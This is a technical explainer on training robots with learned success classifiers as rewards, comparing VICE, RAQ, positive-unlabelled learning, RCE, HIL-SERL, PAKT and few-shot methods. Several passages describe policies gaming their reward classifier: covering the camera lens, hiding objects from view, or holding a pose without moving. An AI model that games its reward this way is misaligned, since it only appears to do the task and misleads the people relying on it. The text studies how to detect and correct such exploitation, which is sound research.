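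Suppose that, over three-step episodes, a steady policy has event probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and a late-spiking policy has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. ALL multiplies the probabilities, so the steady policy scores higher, 0.064 to 0.008. ANY works backwards from the last step. For the late-spiking policy, this gives 0.8, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.838, which is higher than the steady policy's 0.784.

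ANY is the natural query for a task that needs doing only once, but it is more sensitive to small classifier errors because the formula treats each step as an independent chance of success. A policy that stays in a failed state with p = 0.05 for 100 steps therefore gets a success probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

Fu and colleagues first compared the ANY and ALL queries using hand-set probabilities that fell with distance from the target. In Lobber, the block-throwing task described earlier, ANY brought the block closer at its nearest point than ALL did. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated runner has to reach a set position, the closest approach was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL, while the average distances were 1.35 and 1.33. Lobber is the better evidence, because a closest approach can't be larger than the average distance over the same episodes, so at least one of the HalfCheetah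 figures for ALL must be wrong or come from a different measurement.

### One round of VICE

Before training, the user supplies the success examples. Then the program repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The program labels all of these 0 and the success examples 1.
3. The discriminator takes a training step to separate the two sets.
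4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make the event more probable under the chosen query.

The discriminator has AIRL's form, with the learned event probability p_θ in place of exp f. Its log-odds, log p_θ − log π, equal the term inside the sum derived above.

Because π depends on the action, this form needs an action for every success example, but a photograph of a finished task doesn't contain one. Singh and colleagues therefore sample an action from the current policy. They also draw the negatives from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, instead of collecting a fresh batch each round. The original version needed millions of steps, whereas theirs ran on a real robot for 6,200 to 25,000 steps, or 90 minutes to four hours. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) simplifies the method further by dropping the π term and using the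 classifier's log-odds as the reward. It uses 200 goal images per task, which take less than an hour to collect.

### How a false success loses its reward

In the earlier example of the robot that hides the object from the camera, the classifier might have two features, whether the object is missing from its starting place and whether the gripper covers the lens. The gripper never covers the lens in the original training data, so the classifier learns nothing about that feature and relies entirely on the other one.

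| Camera image | Object missing from start | Lens covered | p, frozen | p, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object still at start | No | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Object at goal | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gripper hides object | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the frozen classifier, hiding the object by covering the lens earns log 0.99 = −0.01 per step throughout training, the same as a real success. VICE adds the policy's covered-lens images to the classifier's training set with the label 0. The object is also missing from the success examples, but their lens is uncovered, so the classifier can separate the two groups only by whether the lens is covered. Once it does, hiding the object earns log 0.01 = −4.6 per step.

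This correction needs no human labels because the policy finds the examples itself. But the policy has to exploit an error before examples of it can enter the training set. The correction also works only if false successes look different from real ones. If a covered lens produced the same image as a finished task, retraining would lower the reward for both.

### VICE against a frozen classifier and the true reward

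Fu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a point 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm with seven joints pushes a cylinder to a goal, using camera images and joint readings. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze seen from above.

They compared VICE with a frozen classifier trained on the same success examples and an equal number of states from a policy acting at random. They also trained policies on a true binary reward, which was 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the mean final distance to the goal over five trials under the ALL query, with what appear to be standard deviations in brackets.

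| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |

The ANY query gave the same ranking on every task.

A learned reward can beat the true binary reward, which is always correct but is zero until the policy reaches the goal region. On Ant, a mean of 1.61 with a spread of 1.35 suggests that some runs found the region and others never did. VICE's classifier gives different values to different failures, so the policy can improve before it has succeeded. On Pusher, VICE's results were comparable to those from a hand-written reward that penalised the distances from arm to block and from block to goal. The maze is small enough for a policy to reach the goal by chance. After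 that, the policy no longer needs guidance, and a reward that marks the goal region exactly works better than a learned approximation.

The experiment doesn't establish that the gap between the frozen classifier and VICE is due to classifier exploitation. A frozen classifier can fail because the policy finds states the classifier wrongly accepts, or because its reward is too flat or misleading to guide the policy to the goal. Final distance is large in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The true binary reward has no false positives, yet on Pusher it closed only half of the gap between the frozen classifier and VICE, so poor guidance alone can greatly hurt performance.

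Under the ANY query, the ant trained with the frozen classifier finished an average of 3.93 metres from the goal, further away than it started. A flat reward would not usually do that, so this classifier probably rewarded the wrong states. On Pusher, the frozen classifier scored 0.25 under both queries with almost no variation, which would fit a block that hardly moved. To settle whether the policies exploited the classifier or were poorly guided by it, the experimenters would need to report its output at the end of training. A high output far from the goal would indicate exploitation, and a low one poor guidance. A new frozen classifier trained on all the negatives that VICE had collected would also be a useful control.

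Results on a real robot have the same ambiguity. Singh and colleagues gave each method 80 success examples per task and tested each final policy ten times. Policies trained with the frozen classifier had a 0% success rate at pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and shelving a book. Policies trained with VICE also had a 0% success rate at pushing the mug, but they reached 100% at draping the cloth and 60% at shelving the book.

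### Keeping the reward informative

Constant retraining can also flatten the reward, especially early in training, when the classifier can easily tell the policy's states from the success examples. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, call it critical to restrain the classifier for this reason. Their robot learns both to do a task and to undo it, so it can practise without a person resetting the scene. Its success examples are the last few states of each demonstration. Practice raised success rates by 30 to 70% over behavioural cloning on real manipulation tasks, although VICE was only one part of the system.

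A common way to restrain the classifier is mixup, which trains it on blends of two inputs. An image made of 70% success example and 30% failure gets the label 0.7, so the output has to change gradually between the two classes. *REBOOT* (2023), a system for teaching a robot hand, reports that mixup and a penalty on steep gradients were essential for stable training from images. It also describes how, when the task changes, a new VICE classifier gives almost no reward to anything in the robot's stored experience of other tasks, because it is fitted closely to one goal.

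Smoothing can still leave a reward that points the wrong way, as in the maze described earlier. Li and colleagues found that VICE rewarded closeness to the goal in a straight line, and the agent got stuck behind walls. When MURAL, their uncertainty-aware classifier, learns about each state separately, its output is

p = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where G counts the state's appearances among the success examples and N counts the policy's visits. A state with no history gets 0.5, and after 98 visits without a success example it gets 0.01. In a frozen classifier, a score of 0.5 for every unfamiliar state would be an invitation to exploitation. Here it lasts only until the policy has investigated, so it works as a bonus for exploring. MURAL learned faster than VICE in all seven test environments.

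Luo and colleagues include VICE as an option in their SERL package, but for their own robots they used ordinary success classifiers on two tasks and a hand-written check on the third.

### What happens when the policy succeeds

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, including those where it has completed the task. As the policy improves, more of these labels are wrong.

In the ideal case, real successes lose some of their reward but still get more than failures. Suppose we ignore the action term and the policy spends a share q of its time in success states, distributed among them as the success examples are. By the density-ratio formula for GAIL, the best discriminator then gives those states D = 1/(1 + q), which is 0.91 when q is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50% and 0.5 when it is 100%. It gives 0 to a failure that never appears among the examples.

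Problems begin when the policy's successes differ from the examples. Suppose half the examples show a book in the left slot of a shelf and half in the right, and the policy always uses the left. At the left slot, D is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33, while at the unused right slot it is close to 1. The reward then pushes the policy toward the right slot, even though it was already doing the task correctly.

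A classifier that memorises its positive examples is a more serious problem. With only 80 photographs, a neural network can learn to recognise just those photographs and reject everything else, including the robot's own successes. Singh and colleagues report that VICE typically needs many examples to prevent this, sometimes several thousand. They reduce the number by having a person label some states during training.

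The derivation of VICE also assumes that the negatives come from a fixed, uniform distribution of states, but they come from the states the current policy visits. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their negatives are therefore biased.

### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the policy's states should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, not as negatives. Given the share of successes in the mixture, η, one can estimate the classifier's loss on the failures without knowing which states are failures.

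The method first computes the average loss from labelling all the policy's states as failures, R_u⁰. Part of this loss comes from states that are really successes. The success examples show how large that part should be, since labelling them as failures gives an average loss R_p⁰. Subtracting η R_p⁰ leaves the loss due to real failures. With R_p¹ as the ordinary loss on the success examples, the full objective is

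η R_p¹ + max(0, R_u⁰ − η R_p⁰),

apart from an optional slack term. The maximum is there because a loss on real failures can't be negative, although a flexible network can drive the estimate below zero by memorising the examples.

Suppose that 30% of the policy's states are successes and the classifier correctly gives them p = 0.99. Labelling each of them as a failure gives a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If the average loss over all the policy's states is 1.5, then 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.38 of it comes from states the classifier got right. VICE would train the classifier to reduce the whole 1.5, while the corrected objective removes the 1.38 and leaves 0.12.

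Xu and Denil applied this correction to GAIL, with expert demonstrations as the positives. They tested it on a simulated walker and a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. Every method came close to the expert on the walker. On lifting, the corrected version came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL. On stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance.

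They also tested the lifting discriminators on held-out demonstrations and failures. GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer of the unseen ones. The corrected discriminator accepted all the demonstrations, seen and unseen. Both discriminators rejected nearly all of the unseen failures, so GAIL's growing errors were false negatives.

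A second set of experiments comes closer to isolating exploitation than the VICE comparison does. Xu and Denil trained a reward model on states labelled with the true reward, froze it, and observed how policies exploited it. The walker held a walking pose without moving. The lifting arm dropped the banana and moved the gripper out of the camera's view, and the stacking arm hid all the objects from the camera. In each case the model predicted a high reward.

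To prevent this, they added a discriminator that detects whether a state resembles the reward model's training data, and set the reward to zero if it doesn't. On the lifting task, the frozen reward model alone predicted far more reward than the policy truly earned. Adding a discriminator that treated all the policy's states as negatives made the predictions far too low. The positive-unlabelled discriminator gave the smallest errors and the best policy. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, another common defence, helped on the walker task at first, but performance soon fell.

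The weak point is η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil instead kept it fixed and searched for a value for each task, choosing 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking in the imitation experiments. The discriminator rejected everything when η was too low and accepted everything when it was too high, so an overestimate creates false positives that a policy can exploit. The search also requires a measurement of the true reward, which many users of a learned reward don't have.

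### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, drop the separate reward function. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether an action will lead to success at some future step. The policy then chooses actions with a high C. They weight the two classes so that the classifier's odds, C/(1 − C), equal the probability of future success, with later successes counting less. These odds satisfy a recursive equation:

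odds now = (1 − γ) · p(success in this state) + γ · E[odds at the next step].

During training, each success example gets the label 1. A state from the policy's experience gets the label γw/(1 + γw), where w is the odds at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the label is 0.33 when w = 0.5 and 0 when w = 0. A state on the way to success therefore gets credit for where it leads, whereas VICE would label it a failure.

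The equation also implies a correction for false successes. Suppose the policy stays in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts. If the network can distinguish that state from the success examples, the first term is zero and each update multiplies the odds by γ. The odds shrink towards zero, but with γ = 0.99 they are still at 37% of their original value after a hundred updates. Eysenbach and colleagues did not measure exploitation, so this correction remains a theoretical expectation.

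RCE did better than VICE, positive-unlabelled reward learning and several imitation methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks tested, with 200 success examples for each. On some tasks, including hammering a nail and moving an object between bins, none of the other methods made any progress. RCE did about as well with only 20 examples on pushing and only one on opening a drawer.

Their VICE baseline had no gradient penalty, which may have weakened it. But another baseline with a gradient penalty, a later relative of AIRL, also failed on the hardest tasks. The poor results for positive-unlabelled learning suggest that its gains with full demonstrations don't carry over easily to success examples alone. RCE itself failed on versions of the same seven tasks that used camera images, and its probabilities were too poorly calibrated to reliably estimate how often the policy succeeds.

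RCE does not entirely remove the penalty for repeated success either. Eysenbach and colleagues show that success examples alone can't determine how likely a state is to be a success:

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s).

The denominator is how often the person who provided the examples visited the state, successfully or not, which nobody records. RCE instead uses p(s), how often the state occurs in the robot's own data, and according to the RCE paper, VICE implicitly does the same. If a person usually tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor, the robot will infer that high shelves are better. When the robot repeatedly returns to one kind of success, p(s) rises for those states and their estimated probability of success falls.

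In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, RCE trained on a fixed dataset went straight to the nearer group. When it kept collecting new data with its current policy, it learned to visit both. Eysenbach and colleagues consider this an advantage because the policy still works if some of the examples are mislabelled. But visiting both is wasted effort when reaching any success state is enough, as when a robot only has to put a book in any free slot.

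## Correcting the classifier during training on real robots

VICE needed too much data to run on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues report that it usually needed about 50,000 success examples when the policy worked from images, as well as millions of steps of practice. Their robot took one to two steps a second, so a million steps would have taken seven to ten days of continuous operation.

The step count was high because the original version used an on-policy algorithm, which collects experience with the current policy, uses it to update the policy, and then discards it. Singh and colleagues switched to an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, which keeps every step in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. Their buffer stores the state, the action and the next state, but no reward. Each time the program draws a step from the buffer, it calculates the reward with the latest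 classifier. A correction to the classifier therefore applies immediately to everything the robot has done so far. If the buffer stored the original rewards, the policy would keep learning from false successes even after the classifier was corrected.

Off-policy learning doesn't reduce the number of success examples needed, so Singh and colleagues also have a person label a few states during training.

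### Asking about the state with the highest score

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. A common choice is the example the classifier is least sure about, with p near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well for rewards. Labeling these examples makes the classifier more accurate near the boundary between success and failure, but the policy is trained to reach states with a high p. A label on a state with p = 0.5 may not lower the score of a failure that the classifier confidently accepts.

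Their program instead shows the user the state with the highest p since the last query. Only an accepted state can be a false positive, so labeling the highest-scoring state is most likely to expose one. The rule also avoids using labels on ambiguous failures, which are easy to collect anyway. But it rarely finds false negatives, because if the classifier gives a real success a low score, the program will usually show the user a higher-scoring state instead.

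Singh and colleagues call the combination of VICE and active queries VICE-RAQ. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies success examples, 80 per task on the real robot.
2. The policy acts, and the program adds each step to the replay buffer.
3. The classifier trains to separate the success examples from states in the buffer.
4. The policy trains on steps from the buffer, with rewards from the updated classifier.
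5. Every 250 or 500 steps, the program shows the user the highest-scoring image since the last query. If the user confirms that it shows a success, the program adds it to the success examples.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends. Pushing a mug onto a coaster took 25 queries over 90 minutes, draping a cloth over a box took 50 over four hours, and shelving a book took 75 over three hours. The user answered a yes-or-no question every two to five minutes and labelled less than half a percent of the states.

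VICE-RAQ ignores a "no" from the user because VICE already labels every visited state as a failure. Those labels are what remove false positives, and the queries only supply new success examples from the robot's attempts. The argument that queries remove false positives applies more directly to RAQ, the version without VICE, which starts with labelled examples and adds every answer, "yes" or "no", to the classifier's training set.

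### What the queries achieved

The table adds results for the two methods with queries to the earlier results for VICE and the frozen classifier, again over ten test attempts per task.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push mug onto coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape cloth over box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelve book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

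The comparison between RAQ and the frozen classifier is the best evidence here that labels on high-scoring states help. The success rate rose from 0% to 60% at pushing with 25 labels, and from 0% to 100% at draping with 50. But 75 labels made no difference to shelving, where VICE reached 60% without any labels. A few dozen labels can cover only a few of the ways to fail, whereas VICE gets thousands of negatives without anyone labeling them.

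On the pushing task, VICE went from 0% to 100% with at most 25 extra success examples. Singh and colleagues don't report a run in which VICE had 105 examples from the start, which would show whether it matters that the extra images came from the robot's own attempts. It may matter because a queried success appears among both the success examples and the negatives, so the classifier can't separate the two sets just by memorising the user's photographs.

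Simulated experiments, with five training runs per method and only ten success examples per task, gave a similar ranking. VICE-RAQ did best at opening a door and picking up a ball, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs. On the pushing task, VICE did as well as VICE-RAQ. Singh and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which they received only for success. These policies failed in all but one run on the door task and in most runs on the ball task. As in the original VICE experiments, part of the advantage over other rewards must come from better guidance before the first success.

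The cloth task also shows how a hand-written reward can fail. Singh and colleagues trained a policy to bring the gripper close to a target position, using only the gripper's position as input. The policy moved the gripper in a straight line to the target but left the cloth undraped.

### The return to frozen classifiers

Later systems from some of the same researchers mostly went back to frozen classifiers. Luo and colleagues included VICE in their SERL package, but they used frozen classifiers to train robots to route a cable through a clip and to move an object between bins. The robots succeeded in all 100 attempts at each task. Training took 31 minutes for the cable policy and a total of 105 minutes for the two bin policies, one to move the object and one to move it back.

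Frozen classifiers scored 0% on all three of the 2019 tasks. A likely reason they worked here is that SERL, like the later HIL-SERL, starts with demonstrations of real successes, whereas a policy that starts from nothing may find a false positive first. Both systems also use image networks that have already learned general visual features from a large photo collection. The tasks differ too, and no experiment separates these explanations. Less time to find errors doesn't explain the difference, because HIL-SERL used between 21,000 and 50,000 training steps on three of its tasks, compared with 6,200 to 25,000 in 2019.

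HIL-SERL (*Science Robotics*, 2025) adds two kinds of human correction. Operators collect extra examples of the classifier's mistakes, and they can also take control of the robot with a 3D mouse during training. The program adds their corrective actions to the demonstrations. Luo and colleagues report classifier accuracies of 97% for inserting a memory card, 95% for a solid-state drive, 96% for picking up and plugging in a USB cable, and 97% for pressing the cable into a clip. A classifier that rejected everything would score 83% on a test set with the same proportion of failures as the usual training data.

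The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of these tasks. An imitation method that received the same number of demonstrations and corrections averaged a 49.7% success rate across the full set of tasks. After the robot had carried out the whole motherboard assembly, the computer booted, which is a check that doesn't depend on any classifier.

The operators' corrections to the robot's actions made a large difference on two of the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed them:

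| Training data | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An operator's corrections help the policy get past states where it would otherwise be stuck for a long time. The policy can get stuck in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, and an operator who sees the robot return to that state can steer it away. But the state still earns a reward the next time the policy reaches it, unless someone also adds it to the negative examples and retrains the classifier.

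### Near misses and thresholds

PAKT puts more of the human effort into the classifier's initial training data. For each task, Johannsmeier and Narang collect about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images, nearly four times as many as in HIL-SERL's usual set. The operator drives the robot and holds down a button while the task is in a successful state. The program labels the images recorded while the button is down as positives and all the others as negatives.

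The operator also stages failures that look like successes, such as a part that is only partly inserted or sits unevenly, or a memory card that touches the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang report that these near misses reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable, but they don't give error rates with and without the staged examples. The image network stays frozen while a small set of layers on top of it learns the task, and the whole classifier then stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

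PAKT's threshold of 0.85 further reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose a classifier accepts 98% of successes and 2% of failures at a threshold of 0.5, and 90% of successes and 0.4% of failures at 0.85. The table shows what share of the policy's rewards would then be false.

| Share of states that are successes | False rewards, threshold 0.5 | False rewards, threshold 0.85 |
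|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |

In this example, the higher threshold helps most when the policy rarely succeeds. But missing a success also does the most harm then, because the policy has so few to learn from. Demonstrations reduce this harm by providing other successes. Later in training, the threshold removes few false rewards but still rejects 10% of the real successes.

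A high threshold can't help with a failure that the classifier confidently accepts, such as the covered camera lens in the earlier example.

The threshold also affects which accepted state the policy learns to reach. Once p passes 0.85, raising it further adds no reward, but passing 0.85 sooner makes the reward worth more. PAKT discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, at ten steps a second, so a reward that arrives half a second earlier is worth 16% more. So if a nearly seated part scores 0.86, the reward favors stopping there. Near-miss negatives are valuable because they lower the scores of these states.

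Johannsmeier and Narang don't report results for other thresholds, so we can't tell from their experiments whether 0.85 is a good choice. They mainly compare ways of controlling the robot. Guiding the robot by hand, with a better low-level controller, reduced total interventions by 62% to 86% compared with HIL-SERL. The resulting policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of test attempts, depending on the task. Their reproduction of HIL-SERL reached 88% on the memory-card task and 85% on fitting a busbar, a metal strip that carries electrical power. With the better controller and the original 3D mouse, these figures rose to 99% and 98%. The reward design was the same throughout, so the classifier probably didn't cause the reproduction's lower success rates.

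The paper doesn't specify whether a person or the classifier judged the test attempts. If the classifier did, any false positives would also count as successes in the results.

### A re-adapted reward model against a fixed one

None of these experiments compares a reward model that people keep updating with a fixed one trained on the same data. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its reward model takes the task description and five recent observations and predicts the probability p that the attempt will succeed. At each step the policy receives a reward of p − 1, which is zero when p is 1 and negative otherwise. Using p itself would have rewarded the policy for prolonging an attempt, as GAIL's positive reward does.

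The reward model learns from complete attempts, each labeled with its final outcome. The target at the last step is that outcome, and the target at each earlier step is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes for the next step. This passes information about the outcome back to earlier steps, so nobody has to label individual images.

Wu and colleagues give partial credit, a final target above zero, to failed attempts that resemble successful ones, because some failures just ran out of time. PAKT instead labels near misses as failures. Partial credit gives the policy more guidance, but it could also reward stopping just short of success.

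They tested re-adaptation on two real tasks: moving a carrot from a running conveyor belt to a plate, and placing one badminton shuttlecock on top of another. The initial policies had learned from 20 and 60 demonstrations respectively. The re-adapted reward model went through two rounds:

1. The initial policy made 50 attempts. The reward model trained on them, and the policy then trained on the rewards it gave.
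2. The improved policy made another 50 attempts. The reward model trained further on these, and the policy trained again.

Wu and colleagues trained the fixed reward model once, on all 100 attempts, and then trained a policy on its rewards. Both methods used the same total number of attempts and the same amount of training. The team tested every policy 50 times per task, partly in familiar conditions and partly with changes such as a more distant carrot or a shuttlecock in a new position.

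| Policy | Carrot, familiar | Carrot, changed | Shuttlecock, familiar | Shuttlecock, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 24/25 | 8/25 | 21/30 | 9/20 |
| Re-adapted, round 1 | 25/25 | 10/25 | 26/30 | 12/20 |
| Re-adapted, round 2 | 25/25 | 17/25 | 27/30 | 16/20 |
| Fixed | 24/25 | 12/25 | 26/30 | 13/20 |

Overall, re-adaptation raised the success rate from 72% to 84% on the carrot task and from 78% to 86% on the shuttlecock task. Eight of the ten extra successes came in changed conditions. Four of them came with the distant carrot, where the re-adapted method succeeded in all five trials and the fixed method succeeded in one.

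The samples are small, with totals of 85 and 75 successes out of 100 over both tasks. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. That calculation accounts only for chance in the test attempts, not for differences between training runs, and the results appear to come from a single run per method.

The budgets were matched, so extra data can't explain why re-adaptation did better. The fixed model's data even included 50 attempts by the improved policy, which would not be available to a reward model frozen before reinforcement learning. But the policy also trained in two stages under re-adaptation and in only one with the fixed model. Isolating the effect of updating the reward model would require a third method, in which the policy trains in two stages on the reward model from round 1.

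The experiment also gave the policies little opportunity to exploit the classifier. Within each round, the policy learned only from recorded attempts with known outcomes, and the reward model had trained on those same attempts. The policy could reach new states only when it made the next batch of attempts. The gains are therefore more likely to have come from better guidance than from the removal of false positives. Re-adaptation might matter more in a system like HIL-SERL, where the policy collects new experience throughout training, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

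### How much human work each approach needs

The approaches differ more in how long they occupy a person than in how many labels they need.

| Approach | Before reinforcement learning | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | 80 success examples | 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers |
| HIL-SERL | About 1,200 labelled images and 20 to 30 demonstrations | An operator who watches and takes over when needed |
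| PAKT | About 4,500 labelled images and 20 demonstrations | An operator who watches and guides the robot by hand |
| Re-adapted reward model | 20 or 60 demonstrations | Outcome labels for 100 attempts |

In HIL-SERL, labelling takes only a few minutes, while the training run that follows lasts at least an hour and took six hours on the timing belt task. The operator intervenes less as the policy improves, and eventually not at all, but has to be available until then. PAKT's 20 demonstrations took about three minutes per task, so most of the operator's time there also goes into supervising the training run.

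VICE-RAQ requires much less skill and attention than HIL-SERL, because the user never has to drive the robot and can do something else between questions. This is a major advantage for tasks where a person can recognise success but not demonstrate it. But the robot has to find its first success without help, which would be difficult for precise assembly. HIL-SERL failed completely on all three tested tasks without demonstrations or corrections.

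Active queries would add little work if an operator is already watching the robot. Every few minutes, the operator could check whether the highest-scoring image is a false positive and, if so, add it to the negatives. This seems a better use of a few dozen labels than adding them to the initial training set, because by then the policy's behavior shows which errors it can reach. Retraining would still carry some risk, since changing the classifier also changes the reward in states it already classified correctly.

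The evidence for leaving the classifier frozen comes mainly from closely supervised training. HIL-SERL and PAKT reached near-perfect success rates with demonstrations, carefully chosen negatives and an operator ready to intervene. Neither paper reports how often its classifier labeled failures as successes during training, so it's unclear how much exploitation the operators prevented or how the same classifiers would perform in long unsupervised runs.

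## Learning a success classifier from a few examples

HIL-SERL and PAKT need 1,200 to 4,500 labelled images for each new task, and most of them show failures. Successes are easier to supply. A user who wants a fork to the right of a plate can quickly photograph it there five times, but can't easily photograph every possible failure. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier that learns a new task from five success images, using labelled failures from earlier tasks in place of new ones.

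### Borrowing negatives from earlier tasks

An ordinary classifier trained only on successes can reach zero loss by classifying everything as a success. Xie and colleagues avoid this with meta-learning, which trains a network on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. They build on model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights θ that can fit a new task after only one or a few steps of gradient descent.

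Let f(o; θ) be the probability of success that the network gives to an image o. For each earlier task i, the program draws a few success images o_n and takes an inner step,

θ_i′ = θ + α ∇_θ Σ_n log f(o_n; θ),

where α is the step size. This step uses no failures. The program then tests the adapted network on other images from the same task, with y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure. It changes the starting weights θ to reduce the outer loss,

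−Σ_i Σ_(o,y) [ y log f(o; θ_i′) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(o; θ_i′)) ].

If the inner step produced a network that classified everything as a success, the failures would make the meta-training loss large. Meta-training therefore finds starting weights from which an inner step on successes alone produces a network that gives failures low scores. For a new task, the program runs only the inner step.

An approximation shows what the starting weights have to encode. Let z(o) be the network's log-odds of success for an image and p_n its starting probability for example n. A small inner step then raises z(o) by about

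α Σ_n (1 − p_n) ∇z(o) · ∇z(o_n).

The dot product acts as a learned measure of similarity between the new image and each example. Suppose every image starts at p = 0.1 and α is 1. An image with similarity 1 to all five examples gains 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and ends at p = 0.91. A failure with similarity 0.1 to each gains only 0.45 and ends at p = 0.15. The network learns from the earlier tasks' failures which images should have low similarity to the successes.

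This helps only when the new task resembles the old ones. For object arrangement, Xie and colleagues used 122 earlier tasks, each defined by the relative position of two objects, with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure per task. They put the robot's arm in a random position in each image so the network could learn to ignore it. Because many tasks shared images, the whole set contained only 5,490, fewer than it would take to train five HIL-SERL classifiers.

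### Planning, reinforcement learning and exploitation

To guard against false positives, Xie and colleagues gave no reward when the probability p was below a threshold and a reward of p when it was above. They chose the threshold by testing on a separate set of tasks.

They used this reward for planning on a real robot arm. A second network predicted the camera images that a sequence of actions would produce, and the classifier scored the predictions. The planner sampled many sequences, chose those with the best scores and planned again as the robot moved. This search can exploit errors in both the classifier and the predicted images, even though no policy is being trained. For tasks with two stages, the robot started the second stage when the first stage's classifier reported success, so a false positive would end the first stage too early.

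The robot attempted 20 arrangement tasks with ten pairs of objects that were new to the classifier. One baseline scored each image by its pixel distance from the closest success image. Another measured distance in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images. In the examples Xie and colleagues show, both baselines led the planner to match the arm's position in the success image instead of arranging the objects.

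The few-shot classifier did substantially better. About half of its failures on single-stage tasks came from the planner or the predicted images. Xie and colleagues estimate that the planner could have completed at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward, which implies that the robot completed roughly 70%. Unfamiliar objects elsewhere on the table were the most common cause of failure.

They also tested reinforcement learning in two simulated settings, again with five success images per new task. In one, a gripper had to arrange a string of pearls into a given shape, and in the other, an agent had to find a particular object in a room.

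| | Rope shaping | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 360 | 100 |
| Images for meta-training | 11,800 | 10,200 |
| New tasks tested | 30 | 9 |
| Result with pixel distance | 0.54 | 33.0% |
| Result with autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 44.0% |
| Result with few-shot classifier | 0.27 | 77.8% |
| Result with true distance as reward | 0.16 | Not tested |

The rope figures are median distances from the goal shape, so lower is better. The navigation figures are success rates over 45 trials, judged by a person. The navigation tasks used target objects from meta-training in new combinations, so they are a weaker test of generalisation than the robot experiment.

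On most of the rope tasks where the policy did badly, reinforcement learning had still raised the classifier's reward. This is direct evidence that the policy exploited the classifier despite the threshold. The comparison between VICE and a frozen classifier didn't provide such direct evidence.

The choice of negative examples probably contributed. For each rope task, the negatives were goal shapes from other tasks and 1,000 images from random actions. Neither source includes the states that a policy finds by optimising against this classifier. Xie and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on such states, as VICE does.

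### Keeping some reward for unfamiliar states

MURAL needs no earlier tasks. The user supplies success examples, 150 per task in the experiments, and the policy supplies the negatives, as in VICE. To avoid the near-zero rewards that an ordinary classifier can give far from the goal, Li and colleagues replace its output with conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which measures how well each label could fit a state. To score a state s, the program would:

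1. Add s to the data as a success, retrain the classifier and record p₁, the probability of success it now gives s.
2. Add s as a failure instead, retrain and record p₀, the probability of failure it now gives s.
3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If nothing in the data resembles s, the classifier can fit either label almost perfectly, so the reward is close to 0.5. If s lies among many of the policy's failures, the classifier fits the success label poorly, so the reward is low.

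The calculation is simple when the classifier learns about each state separately, because its best estimate is the share of successes among that state's labels. For a state that the policy has visited three times and that has no success examples, adding a success gives p₁ = 1/4 and adding a failure gives p₀ = 1, so the reward is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. An ordinary classifier fitted to the same data would give zero.

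| Success examples at this state | Policy visits | p₁ | p₀ | CNML reward | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | No estimate |
| 0 | 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 98 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
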